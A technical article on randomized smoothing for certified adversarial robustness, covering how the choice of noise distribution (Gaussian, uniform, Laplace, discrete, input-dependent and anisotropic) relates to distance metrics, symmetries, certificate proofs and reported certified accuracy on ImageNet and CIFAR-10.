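# Choosing the noise distribution for randomized smoothing, by input type and perturbation distance

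## How added noise yields a robustness guarantee, and when it respects a symmetry

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. It works with any model that assigns labels to data, such as images, graphs or sets of points in space. The method runs the model on many randomly perturbed copies of the input and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, a statistical argument shows that no small change to the input can change the result. The probability distribution of the perturbations determines which changes count as small and how wide the margin must be. Choosing this distribution is most of the design work, and one that suits photographs can be useless for graphs or text.

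Randomized smoothing defends neural networks against adversarial examples. To make one, an attacker alters a correctly classified input so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the network returns a different label. A common example is a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car read it as a yield sign. Most early defences were heuristics, and stronger attacks broke many of them soon after publication. A certified defence comes with a proof, for each input, that no change up to a stated size will alter the prediction.

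### Four ways to measure a change

Stating a size requires a distance. Four are in common use, and they can disagree about which of two changes is the larger. Take an input with four entries and two possible changes to it, (3, 0, −4, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2):

| Distance | What it measures | (3, 0, −4, 0) | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 7 | 8 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 5 | 4 |
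| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 4 | 2 |
| ℓ0 | number of changed entries | 2 | 4 |

The sticker on the stop sign is small in ℓ0 distance because it changes few pixels, though it may change those completely. A shift in lighting changes every pixel a little, so it is small in ℓ∞ and very large in ℓ0. In ℓ2, on images with intensities rescaled to the range 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 allows a change of the full 255 brightness steps in one pixel, 25 steps in each of a hundred pixels, or 8 steps in each of a thousand.

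The threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make to the input. It is usually a ball of radius r around the original input, measured in one chosen distance. The certified radius of a prediction is the largest r for which the proof guarantees that the prediction stays the same.

### The smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier f from a base classifier h, typically a neural network. Each input x has a smoothing measure μ_x, the probability distribution of noisy copies of x. For input x, f returns the label that h gives most often to samples from μ_x. In the simplest and most common case, the noise is additive, so a noisy copy is x + z, where z is drawn from the same distribution q for every x.

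The proof makes no assumption about the base classifier's architecture or training. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property, meaning that the certificate depends on the model only through its probability of returning each label under noise. A bad base classifier still gives a bad smoothed one. In high dimension, noisy images look almost nothing like clean ones, and there is no reason to expect a network trained only on clean images to classify them well. People therefore train the base classifier on noisy copies too.

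The first certificates of this kind came from the theory of data privacy. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about a database without exposing any one record. A randomized computation A meets it if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of outputs,

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ,

with small numbers ε and δ. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated the pixels of an image as the records. If a network's randomized output is private in this sense, then a small change to the pixels can shift its average scores only by a bounded amount. Their system, PixelDP, adds Laplace or Gaussian noise to the image or to an early layer of the network and averages the scores over many runs. It certifies the top label when that label's average score exceeds e^(2ε)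 times the runner-up's, plus (1 + e^ε)δ. This was the first certified defence to work on a network of ImageNet size, ImageNet being the standard large collection of labelled photographs.

The PixelDP test is sound but stricter than necessary, as a case with two labels shows. Let ε = 1 and δ = 0. The test then requires the top score to exceed e² ≈ 7.4 times the other, which means a score above 0.88. But the privacy inequality alone implies that the wrong label's score can grow by a factor of at most e ≈ 2.7, so it stays below one half whenever the top score is above 0.82. The test is stricter because it assumes that the top score falls as far as it can while the other rises as far as it can, and these two worst cases cannot happen together. Li and colleagues soon improved the bound for Gaussian noise with tools from information theory. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial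 Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then replaced both analyses with an exact one.

### The worst classifier consistent with the vote

Suppose the base classifier returns label A on noisy copies of x with probability ρ = 0.9, and an attacker replaces x with x′. The smoothed classifier still returns A if the base classifier returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x′. We can't compute that share directly because the decision regions of a large network are too complicated. But we do know that the region where the base classifier returns any label other than A has probability 0.1 under μ_x. The smoothed classifier is therefore guaranteed to return A at x′ if every region with probability 0.1 under μ_x has probability less than 1/2 under μ_x′.

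A toy example has only four possible noisy inputs:

| Noisy input | Probability starting from x | Probability starting from x′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| c | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| d | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |

With ρ = 0.9, a base classifier can mislabel outcomes whose probabilities in the column for x add up to 0.1. The worst classifier mislabels the outcomes with the highest ratio of probability under x′ to probability under x. The highest ratio is for d, which has probability 0.05 under x and 0.20 under x′. The remaining 0.05 covers a third of c, which adds 0.067 under x′, for a total of 0.267. No classifier with ρ = 0.9 can mislabel more than 26.7% of the noisy copies of x′, so the prediction is safe. With ρ = 0.7, the limit under x is 0.3, which covers all of d, all of c and a third of b, for a total of exactly 0.5 under x′. The change from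 x to x′ is therefore harmless whenever ρ is above 0.7, and below that no proof is possible from ρ alone.

This is the Neyman–Pearson argument. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the lemma behind it in 1933 for hypothesis tests, which should detect an effect as often as possible at a fixed rate of false alarms. The wrong-label region corresponds to the region where a test raises the alarm. Ranking by likelihood ratio is optimal because any other region with the same probability under the unshifted noise contains a piece we could swap for one with a higher ratio. Including a third of c means that the classifier answers at random on c, giving the wrong label a third of the time. With continuous noise, such splitting is necessary only where the ratio is constant over a whole region, as with uniform noise.

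Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, put the argument in a form that covers any additive noise. They define a growth function

G_q(p, v) = the largest value of q(U − v) over all regions U with q(U) = p.

In words, it is the most probability that a region of probability p can have after the attacker shifts the noise by v. If B is the set of shifts open to the attacker, the prediction is safe when

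G_q(1 − ρ, v) < 1/2 for every v in B.

The certified radius is the largest radius of the ball B for which this holds. The formula for each noise distribution comes from solving this inequality, and the shape of the noise determines how hard it is to solve. For Gaussian noise, the likelihood ratio changes only along the direction of v, so the worst wrong-label region is a half-space and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(ρ) in ℓ2 distance, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With uniform noise, however, the shifted noise reaches some points that the original noise never reaches, and the worst classifier can mislabel all of them without lowering ρ.

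The bound cannot be improved without more information, since the greedy classifier is a possible base classifier. Cohen and colleagues proved for Gaussian noise that, for every perturbation longer than the certified radius, some base classifier has the observed label probabilities and changes its vote. Real networks usually aren't this worst case, so their true robustness tends to exceed the certificate. Certifying more of that robustness requires measuring more about the network than ρ. Yang and colleagues report that one algorithm that does this, by Dvijotham and colleagues, is about 100 times slower.

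Most practical implementations lump all the wrong labels together, which weakens the guarantee. If the top label gets 45% of the vote and ten others share the rest evenly, the vote may be stable, but ρ is below one half, so the argument above certifies nothing. Tracking the runner-up separately would help in such cases.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute ρ exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first guess the winning label from a small batch of noisy copies of the input (100 in their experiments). They then draw a fresh batch of 100,000 copies, count how often the guessed label appears, and compute a lower confidence bound on its probability. This bound replaces ρ in the certificate, and the procedure abstains if the bound does not exceed one half. The batches are separate because using the same samples to pick the label and estimate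 its probability would bias the estimate upwards.

The confidence bound fails with probability at most α, which the same paper sets to 0.001. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the bound is about 0.989. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on ρ is α^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. Because the bound cannot exceed this value, the certified radius is also limited, to about 3.8σ for Gaussian noise. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r, so plots of it fall abruptly to zero at the maximum radius.

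Because certification needs so many samples, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer samples. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of the images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which builds networks with deterministic guarantees, criticizes smoothing for the computation it requires and for its reliance on chance. It argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% rules smoothing out where guarantees must be absolute. The objection to computation is fair, but the objection to chance is weaker than it looks, because the failure rate α affects the ceiling on ρ only through its logarithm. With 100,000 samples, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the ceiling from 0.99993 to 0.99986 and the largest Gaussian radius from 3.8σ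 to about 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy hardly depends on α.

### Symmetries of the task

Many kinds of data have a symmetry that a good model should respect. A file that stores a set of points lists them in an arbitrary order, so a classifier should return the same label for any reordering. Other outputs should change with the input. If a model predicts a path from drone footage, turning the camera should turn the predicted path.

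In group theory, a group is a collection of transformations that contains the one that does nothing, an inverse for each member, and the combination of any two members. Its action on a set of inputs defines how each transformation g turns an input x into an input g•x. Applying h and then g must give the same result as applying their combination. The group may act differently on inputs and outputs. A model f is equivariant if f(g•x) = g•f(x) for every x and g. If the group leaves every output unchanged, this reduces to f(g•x) = f(x), and the model is invariant.

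If a classifier is invariant under a symmetry, its certificate covers inputs outside the certified ball. For example, swapping two distant points in a list leaves the shape unchanged, but the ℓ2 distance between the old list and the new one is too large for any certified ball to contain the swap. If the classifier is invariant under reordering and its prediction is constant on the ball, then the prediction is also constant on every reordering of every member of the ball. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) proved this for equivariant models generally in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*. A traditional certificate then holds for the distance that remains after aligning the two inputs as well as the symmetry allows. Nobody has to compute this distance, which matters for graphs, where it is the edit distance and deciding whether it lies below a given threshold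 is NP-hard.

All of this requires the smoothed model to have the symmetry, which an equivariant base classifier does not guarantee. For example, if the noise on the first point in the list is ten times as strong as on the others, the vote depends on which point comes first, even though the base classifier ignores the order.

Schuchardt and colleagues show that the smoothed model is equivariant if three components are equivariant: the base model, the family of smoothing measures, and the voting rule, which turns the distribution of base outputs into one prediction. The family of smoothing measures is equivariant if taking a noisy copy of g•x gives the same distribution as taking a noisy copy of x and then applying g to it. The voting rule is equivariant if transforming all the base outputs by g transforms the prediction by g. The proof shows that replacing x by g•x transforms the distribution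 of noisy copies by g, then the distribution of base outputs, and finally the prediction.

Majority voting respects the symmetry when the task is invariant and the output is a single class label, because g leaves labels unchanged. It also does so when the model gives one label to each node of a graph and renumbering the nodes permutes the labels. For numerical outputs, averaging the base outputs respects any affine transformation of the output. An elementwise median respects permutations of the outputs and transformations that rescale and shift each output separately, but not rotations in general. Center smoothing is suited to outputs that rotate, such as the forces on the atoms of a molecule. It returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the base outputs, and it respects every isometry of the output space, meaning every transformation that preserves distances.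 In practice the symmetry holds only up to sampling error, since two runs with different random draws may not agree exactly.

### Which symmetries additive noise respects

For additive noise, the condition on the measures can be checked in a line or two. The first case is a translation, which adds a fixed vector t to the input. The noisy copy of x + t is x + t + z, and shifting the noisy copy of x by t gives x + z + t. These are equal, so additive noise respects every translation, whatever the noise distribution.

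Consider an invertible linear map Q, such as a permutation of the entries or a rotation. Adding noise z to Qx gives Qx + z, while applying Q to the noisy copy of x gives Q(x + z) = Qx + Qz. Additive noise respects Q if and only if these two results have the same distribution, which means that Qz has the same distribution as z.

Noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each coordinate, a product measure, passes this test for every permutation of the coordinates. This includes turning a square image by 90 degrees, which only permutes its pixels. Such noise can fail for other rotations. For example, uniform noise on two coordinates fills a square, and rotating the coordinate system by 45 degrees tilts that square onto its corner, which changes the distribution. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction passes for all rotations and reflections. No nonzero additive noise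 passes for rescaling the input by a factor of two, because rescaling doubles the spread of z.

Noise on discrete data is often not additive, but the argument for permutations still applies, because noise applied to each entry independently and by the same rule does not depend on the entry's position. On graphs, the rule for node attributes can differ from the rule for edges, because renumbering the nodes never swaps an attribute with an edge.

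### The five-row table

Schuchardt and colleagues summarize the choice of noise in a table. An input is an array of N elements with D features each, such as N points with three coordinates. In the uniform and Laplace rows, λ is the scale parameter that the original writes as σ.

| Input domain | Distance | Group action | Smoothing measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers, N × D | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | permutation, translation | uniform on (−λ, λ) |
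| Real numbers, N × D | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | permutation, translation | Laplace with scale λ |
| Real numbers, N × D | ℓ2 | Euclidean isometries | Gaussian with standard deviation σ |
| Integers, N × D | ℓ0 | permutation | discrete smoothing, after Lee and colleagues |
| Binary attributed graphs: N × D attributes and N × N possible edges | edit cost | graph isomorphism | sparsity-aware smoothing |

Edit cost is a weighted count of the attributes and edges that an attacker inserts or deletes. A graph isomorphism renumbers the nodes. Sparsity-aware smoothing flips zeros and ones at different rates.

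Each row of the table means that a certificate exists for the listed distance and that smoothing preserves the listed symmetry, not that the noise is the best available. The uniform and Laplace rows differ only in the noise, so the table gives no basis for choosing between them. A certificate's radius may also be too small to be useful. For example, any ℓ1 certificate yields an ℓ∞ certificate through the inequality ‖v‖₁ ≤ d‖v‖∞, where d is the number of entries, but the radius shrinks by a factor of d, which is more than a hundred thousand for a colour photograph.

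The table also omits some symmetries. Uniform and Laplace noise are symmetric about zero, so by the test above they respect a change of sign in any single coordinate. Every isometry of ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distance is a combination of permutations, sign changes and translations. In each of the three rows for real numbers, then, the noise respects every isometry of the distance beside it. Gaussian noise preserves more symmetries partly because ℓ2 distance has more of them.

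### Comparing noises at equal strength

Wider noise generally gives larger certified radii at the same ρ, but it also makes inputs harder for the base classifier to classify correctly. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1.0 lowered the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy from 67% to 57% to 44%. Very wide noise makes the smoothed classifier nearly constant, and therefore robust but useless. So comparing two noise distributions means little unless they are equally strong by some agreed measure.

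Yang and colleagues match noise distributions by their standard deviation per coordinate, σ. Uniform noise on (−λ, λ) has variance λ²/3, so λ = √3σ. Laplace noise with scale λ has variance 2λ², so λ = σ/√2. Comparing the two at equal λ would badly distort the result, because Laplace noise would have about 2.4 times the standard deviation of uniform noise. Yang and colleagues train models over the same range of σ for each distribution and report the best certified accuracy at each radius, which removes most of the remaining dependence on how the scales are matched. The convention has no obvious counterpart for noise that flips bits or deletes words.

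### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate of radius R at an input means that, with confidence 1 − α, the smoothed prediction is constant within R of that input under one particular distance metric. The confidence applies to each input separately, so a test set of 10,000 images at α = 0.001 could plausibly produce up to ten false certificates.

A certified prediction stays constant within the certified radius, but it may still be wrong. Certified accuracy counts only predictions that are both constant and correct, but computing it requires the true labels, which nobody has for new inputs once a system is in use. Even with a sound certificate, the sampled procedure will often abstain if an attacker stays just inside the certified radius and pushes the vote close to an even split.

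A large certified radius is not evidence that an input is free of tampering. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes attacks that use large perturbations to move an image far into the region of a wrong class, where the defence certifies the wrong label. *Certified but fooled breaking certified defenses with ghost certificates* does this with changes to ImageNet photographs that people do not notice, and the wrong label still gets a larger radius than the right one had. Both attacks are consistent with the theorem. If the wrong label has a valid certificate of radius R at the altered image, then the original image, which has a different label, must be at least R away. The attacks succeed because a change can be large in ℓ2 distance and still be invisible.

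*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) makes a general criticism on this basis. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but users may take "guaranteed" to mean that the prediction is correct or that no attack has occurred. One of the gaps the paper lists is "detection without distinction": a small certified radius can flag an input close to a decision boundary, but it does not show whether the input was manipulated or is there naturally. The paper also objects that the norm in the proof need not match the changes that real attackers make. It includes a section on opposing views and seems to have drawn no published reply so far.

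The criticism is strongest when an attacker chooses the size and kind of the change, and much weaker when physics or an instrument limits the change. Schuchardt and colleagues certified predictions of the forces between atoms mainly against measurement errors and errors carried over from earlier simulation steps, and the likely size of such errors can be estimated beforehand.

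## Real-valued inputs under ℓ2 distance: Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise is the standard choice for ℓ2 distance. It adds an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, and its certificate is the simplest in the field. A prediction with top-label probability ρ holds within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(ρ). Since 2019, researchers have also tried noise with other shapes, noise that changes with the input, and noise that is stronger in some directions. Certified accuracy has risen greatly since then, but mostly for reasons other than these changes to the noise.

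### From the likelihood ratio to the radius

Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + v. The Neyman–Pearson argument ranks each noisy input z by its density under the shifted noise divided by its density under the original noise. For Gaussian noise this ratio is

exp( v·(z − x)/σ² − ‖v‖²/(2σ²) ).

The ratio depends on z only through v·(z − x), which measures how far the noise moves the input in the attacker's direction. The worst base classifier therefore gives the wrong label to every point beyond some plane perpendicular to v.

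The position of the plane follows from ρ. Measured along v, the noise is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The region beyond the plane must have probability 1 − ρ, which puts the plane at distance σΦ⁻¹(ρ) from x. Moving the input by ‖v‖ towards the plane shortens that distance by ‖v‖. When the input reaches the plane, half of the noisy copies fall on each side and the vote is tied. In the notation of the growth function,

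G(1 − ρ, v) = Φ( ‖v‖/σ − Φ⁻¹(ρ) ),

which is below one half exactly when ‖v‖ < σΦ⁻¹(ρ).

With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.13 at ρ = 0.6, 0.64 at ρ = 0.9 and 1.16 at ρ = 0.99. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 removes nine tenths of the remaining errors but less than doubles the radius. The sampling ceiling for 100,000 noisy copies is 3.8σ, or 1.9. Many recent papers use only 10,000 copies, which lowers the ceiling to 3.2σ, or 1.6. A million copies would raise the ceiling only to about 4.3σ.

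Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves a two-label linear classifier unchanged and that the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(ρ) equals the true distance to its decision boundary. For other classifiers, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true one. They construct a one-dimensional example in which the base classifier gives the wrong label only on an interval centred on the input, with probability just under one half. Any move away from the centre makes the wrong label less likely, so the smoothed prediction never changes. The certified radius is still close to zero, because ρ contains no information about where the errors lie.

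The formula does not include the input's dimension. A fixed ℓ2 radius covers a smaller change per pixel in a larger image, but Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images also tolerate more noise. If the height and width double and the classifier first averages every 2 × 2 block of pixels, noise with twice the standard deviation produces the same noisy small image as before, so the certified radius doubles. However, the same visible change, copied into four times as many pixels, also has twice the ℓ2 length, so in this construction the larger radius covers no more visible change than before.

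### Certified accuracy since 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on noisy ImageNet photographs and certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. On CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, they used a 110-layer network and certified 61% at radius 0.25, 43% at 0.5 and 22% at 1.0. Certified accuracy fell when the training noise differed from the noise used for voting, and too little training noise did more harm than too much.

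Later work mostly kept the Gaussian noise and improved the base classifier. Salman and colleagues put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. The certificate still holds because it applies to any base classifier, including two networks in sequence. Carlini and colleagues then took the denoiser from a diffusion model. Such a model generates images by removing Gaussian noise in many small steps, so it has already learned to estimate the noise at each level. Their method picks the step whose noise level matches σ and removes all the noise in one pass.

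The denoiser makes mistakes, however. If the true noise is ε and the model estimates ε̂, both in units of σ, the classifier receives x + σ(ε − ε̂) instead of the clean image. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, train the classifier on the worst of these errors. They draw random noise, adjust it by a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss, denoise the result and train on it. Their ImageNet figures appear to be the strongest for ℓ2 distance from 2025 and 2026:

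| Base classifier, always with Gaussian noise | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser and pretrained classifier | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| The same, classifier fine-tuned on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| The same, fine-tuned on adversarially chosen noise (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

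None of the improvement comes from the noise distribution. The second row adds a denoiser and also uses a much stronger classifier than the top row, so the ImageNet figures don't show how much each contributes. CIFAR-10 gives a cleaner comparison because Hedayatnia and colleagues use the same 110-layer architecture throughout. There, training the classifier on denoised images helps far more than adding the denoiser alone. At radius 1.0, adding the denoiser to a pretrained classifier raises certified accuracy from 22% to 23%. Fine-tuning on denoised images raises it to 42.8%, and adversarially chosen noise raises it to 46.6%.

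The last row of the table is based on 100 test images, so each figure has a standard error of four to five points. The one-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning at radius 2.0 is therefore too small to be meaningful, though the lead is five to seven points at the other three radii shown. Radius 3.0 is also close to the maximum of 3.2 for σ = 1 and 10,000 copies, and certifying an image there requires the classifier to mislabel at most three of those copies. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, denoising trails SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, by 69.6% to 74.9%.

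*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise analytically through a local linear approximation of the network. It reports much higher certified accuracy and nearly ten times faster certification, though its CIFAR-10 comparison uses ℓ1 distance. A linear approximation can differ from the real network on noisy inputs, so these figures are comparable with sampled certificates only if the method bounds that difference.

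Gaussian noise has a practical advantage unrelated to the certificate, because diffusion models already provide strong denoisers for it. Someone proposing another noise distribution may have to train a denoiser.

### Other spherical noises

Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, but so are many other distributions. Yang and colleagues tried several for ℓ2 distance, including uniform noise on a ball, exponential noise and noise with power-law tails, and none beat the Gaussian. Their theorem on optimal noise shape does not rank these distributions, because it applies only when ρ is near one half and requires spherical level sets, which all of them can have.

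Uniform noise on a ball shows what happens at higher values of ρ. When the attacker shifts the ball, part of it leaves the original ball, and the worst classifier can mislabel that part for free. In high dimension, the certified radius works out at about 2σΦ⁻¹(1/4 + ρ/2), with σ again the standard deviation per coordinate:

| ρ | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise on a ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
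| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.05σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 1.32σ |
| 1 | unlimited | 1.35σ |

Gaussian noise and uniform noise on an ℓ2 ball give about the same certified radius when the top class barely wins the vote, but the uniform noise gives a much smaller one when the top class wins clearly. Even if every noisy sample receives the same label, the certified radius under uniform noise is at most 1.35σ, where σ is the noise's standard deviation in each coordinate.

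Less extreme changes of shape make almost no difference. In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied densities proportional to exp(−‖z‖^η/(2s^η)), where η = 2 gives the Gaussian and the scale s is chosen to keep the average squared length of the noise fixed. They derive an approximate formula for the radius that does not contain η and that approaches the Gaussian one as the dimension grows. This is because in high dimension nearly all the noise has length close to σ√d, where d is the number of coordinates, so its component along any single direction is almost normally distributed, whatever the exponent. The approximation requires η to be far smaller than d, so it does not cover uniform noise in a ball, which is the limit of very large η.

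Their experiments match the formula. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 stayed between 37.9% and 38.0% for exponents of 1, 2, 4 and 8. So some other distributions work as well as the Gaussian for ℓ2 distance, but there is no reason to switch to them.

### Measuring the classifier under a second noise

The certificate is already the best possible given ρ alone, so a larger radius at the same ρ requires more information about the base classifier. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also measure how often the classifier returns the top label under a second noise distribution. The vote does not change, and the extra probability is used only in the proof, to limit which parts of the input space the worst-case classifier can mislabel.

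The four-outcome example from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose a second noise produces only the outcomes c and d, each half the time:

| Noisy input | Starting from x | Starting from x′ | Second noise at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| c | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| d | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With ρ = 0.7 and no further information, no certificate was possible, because the worst classifier could get exactly half of the noisy copies of x′ wrong. Suppose the classifier also returns the right label 80% of the time under the second noise. If it gets c right, it can then mislabel only two fifths of d, which accounts for 0.02 of its allowed error of 0.30. The remaining 0.28 must fall in b. The wrong label therefore gets at most 0.08 + 0.28 = 0.36 of the vote at x′, which is less than half, so the prediction is safe.

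On ImageNet, the second noise is the original noise restricted to short vectors. If the network is almost always right on those, its errors must lie further out. This rules out the half-space that defines the ordinary worst case, because that half-space cuts through the region of short vectors. Ranking by likelihood ratio is not enough to prove this, so Li and colleagues treat it as an optimization problem with two constraints and solve it numerically. They split the samples and the permitted failure probability equally between the two noises.

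They use the method with a generalized Gaussian, which has density proportional to ‖z‖^(−2k) exp(−‖z‖²/(2s²)), with k slightly below d/2. The added factor spreads the length of the noise over a wide range, so that short vectors are common. If the classifier makes no errors on the shorter part of ordinary Gaussian noise, they prove a radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d. At ImageNet's dimension this would be about 7.8σ, twice the usual ceiling. But no finite sample can establish that there are no errors, and in their simulations sampling error quickly removes most of the radius's growth with dimension.

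Double sampling produced modest gains in measured performance. For an ImageNet network trained on generalized Gaussian noise, it raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 13.7% to 18.7%, using the same total number of samples. With a stronger training method, certified accuracy rose from 19.1% to 22.6%. Li and colleagues concede that ordinary Gaussian noise, combined with strong training and the ordinary certificate, does as well or slightly better.

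Shu and colleagues varied the exponent η of the generalized Gaussian under double sampling. In theory, smaller exponents should help when the classifier makes no errors on short noise vectors. Real networks do make such errors, and larger exponents worked better for them. Raising η from 2 to 8 increased certified accuracy on ImageNet from 18.8% to 20.7% at radius 2.0, and from 2.2% to 8.6% at radius 3.25. Plain Gaussian noise with double sampling reached 21.5% and 10.1% at the same radii, even though the networks had trained on generalized Gaussian noise. They conclude that the Gaussian is probably the upper limit of this family. Measuring a second probability is therefore much better supported than replacing the noise used in the vote.

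### Noise whose strength depends on the input

A single σ sets the same trade-off between accuracy and certified radius for every input. Some images keep their predicted label under heavy noise while others lose it under light noise, so a natural alternative would be to choose σ for each input.

Letting σ depend on the input breaks the proof. The value of ρ measured at x describes the classifier under noise of strength σ(x). If the attacker's input x′ receives a different strength, the noise distribution there is no longer a shifted copy of the one at x. In high dimension, even a tiny difference in strength can leave the two distributions with almost no overlap. On ImageNet, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.50 has length 194, give or take about 0.4, while noise with σ = 0.51 has length 198, so a base classifier could be right on nearly all inputs with one noise level and wrong on nearly all with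 the other. Súkeník and colleagues showed in 2022 that a Neyman–Pearson proof can therefore allow σ to vary only very slowly.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids the problem by keeping σ constant near each input. If every point within some distance of x receives the same σ, the model behaves there exactly like one with fixed noise, so the usual certificate applies. To prove that σ is constant, the method uses a separate smoothed classifier, with its own fixed noise, to choose σ from a few values such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. This classifier certifies its choice within a radius R_σ. The label classifier then runs with the chosen noise and certifies its prediction within a radius R_c. The final certified radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c, and the two failure probabilities add up. There is also a computer-checked version of the proofs in the proof language Lean.

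The guarantee is an ordinary ℓ2 ball, so the results are directly comparable with those of fixed noise. On ImageNet they are mixed:

| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5, no fine-tuning | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0, no fine-tuning | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen σ, no fine-tuning | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
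| Chosen σ, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 over an earlier method with input-dependent noise. However, fixed noise at σ = 0.5 does better than their method at all three radii without any fine-tuning, and fixed noise at σ = 1.0 does better at radius 2.0. Their method's advantage is that one model gives useful certificates over the whole range, which suits users who don't know in advance which radius they will need. On CIFAR-10 it took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

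### Noise that is stronger in some directions

Noise can also differ between coordinates. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give a general theorem for this case, which also covers noises other than the Gaussian. Suppose coordinate i receives noise with standard deviation σ_i. Dividing each coordinate by its σ_i turns the noise into an ordinary Gaussian with standard deviation 1, which certifies a ball of radius Φ⁻¹(ρ). Undoing the division stretches the ball into an ellipsoid:

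√( Σ (v_i/σ_i)² ) < Φ⁻¹(ρ).

The largest ℓ2 ball inside the certified region has radius min(σ_i)·Φ⁻¹(ρ), so the coordinate with the weakest noise determines the ℓ2 guarantee. For example, with σ₁ = 0.25, σ₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the region is an ellipse that extends 0.32 in one direction and 1.28 in the other. Equal noise of 0.5 would certify a disc of radius 0.64 at the same ρ, which has the same area but twice the guaranteed ℓ2 radius. To match that radius, the unequal noise would have to raise ρ to about 0.995. This is possible if the noise is weaker on the pixels that the classifier relies on most, and Hong and colleagues train neural networks to find suitable noise levels. They report up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy at large radii. Such a gain improves the guarantee against an ℓ2 attacker only if "radius" means the ellipsoid's shortest half-axis rather than an average of its size.

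In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) choose the noise directions from data. For each input, they find the 500 nearest examples in a reference set, compute how these vary, and add Gaussian noise that varies in the same proportions. They aim for robustness to natural variation, such as a slightly larger lesion in an X-ray, rather than to arbitrary attacks. The certified ellipsoid extends further in directions where the neighbours differ more. It lies within the space that the neighbours span, which has at most 500 dimensions. The certificate does not cover changes with even a small component outside that space, so the certified ℓ2 radius in the full input space is zero.

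Here the noise depends on x, but the proof holds it fixed. The certificate compares the votes at x and at a nearby point z, using the noise computed for x at both. A deployed system that receives z would look up the neighbours of z and use different noise, which the certificate does not cover. The theorem of Hong and colleagues has the same limitation when a network generates the σ_i from the input, but not when all inputs share one set of values. Holding the noise fixed is reasonable for measuring how stable a given prediction is under natural variation, but it does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who submits z, which the method of Sun and colleagues does.

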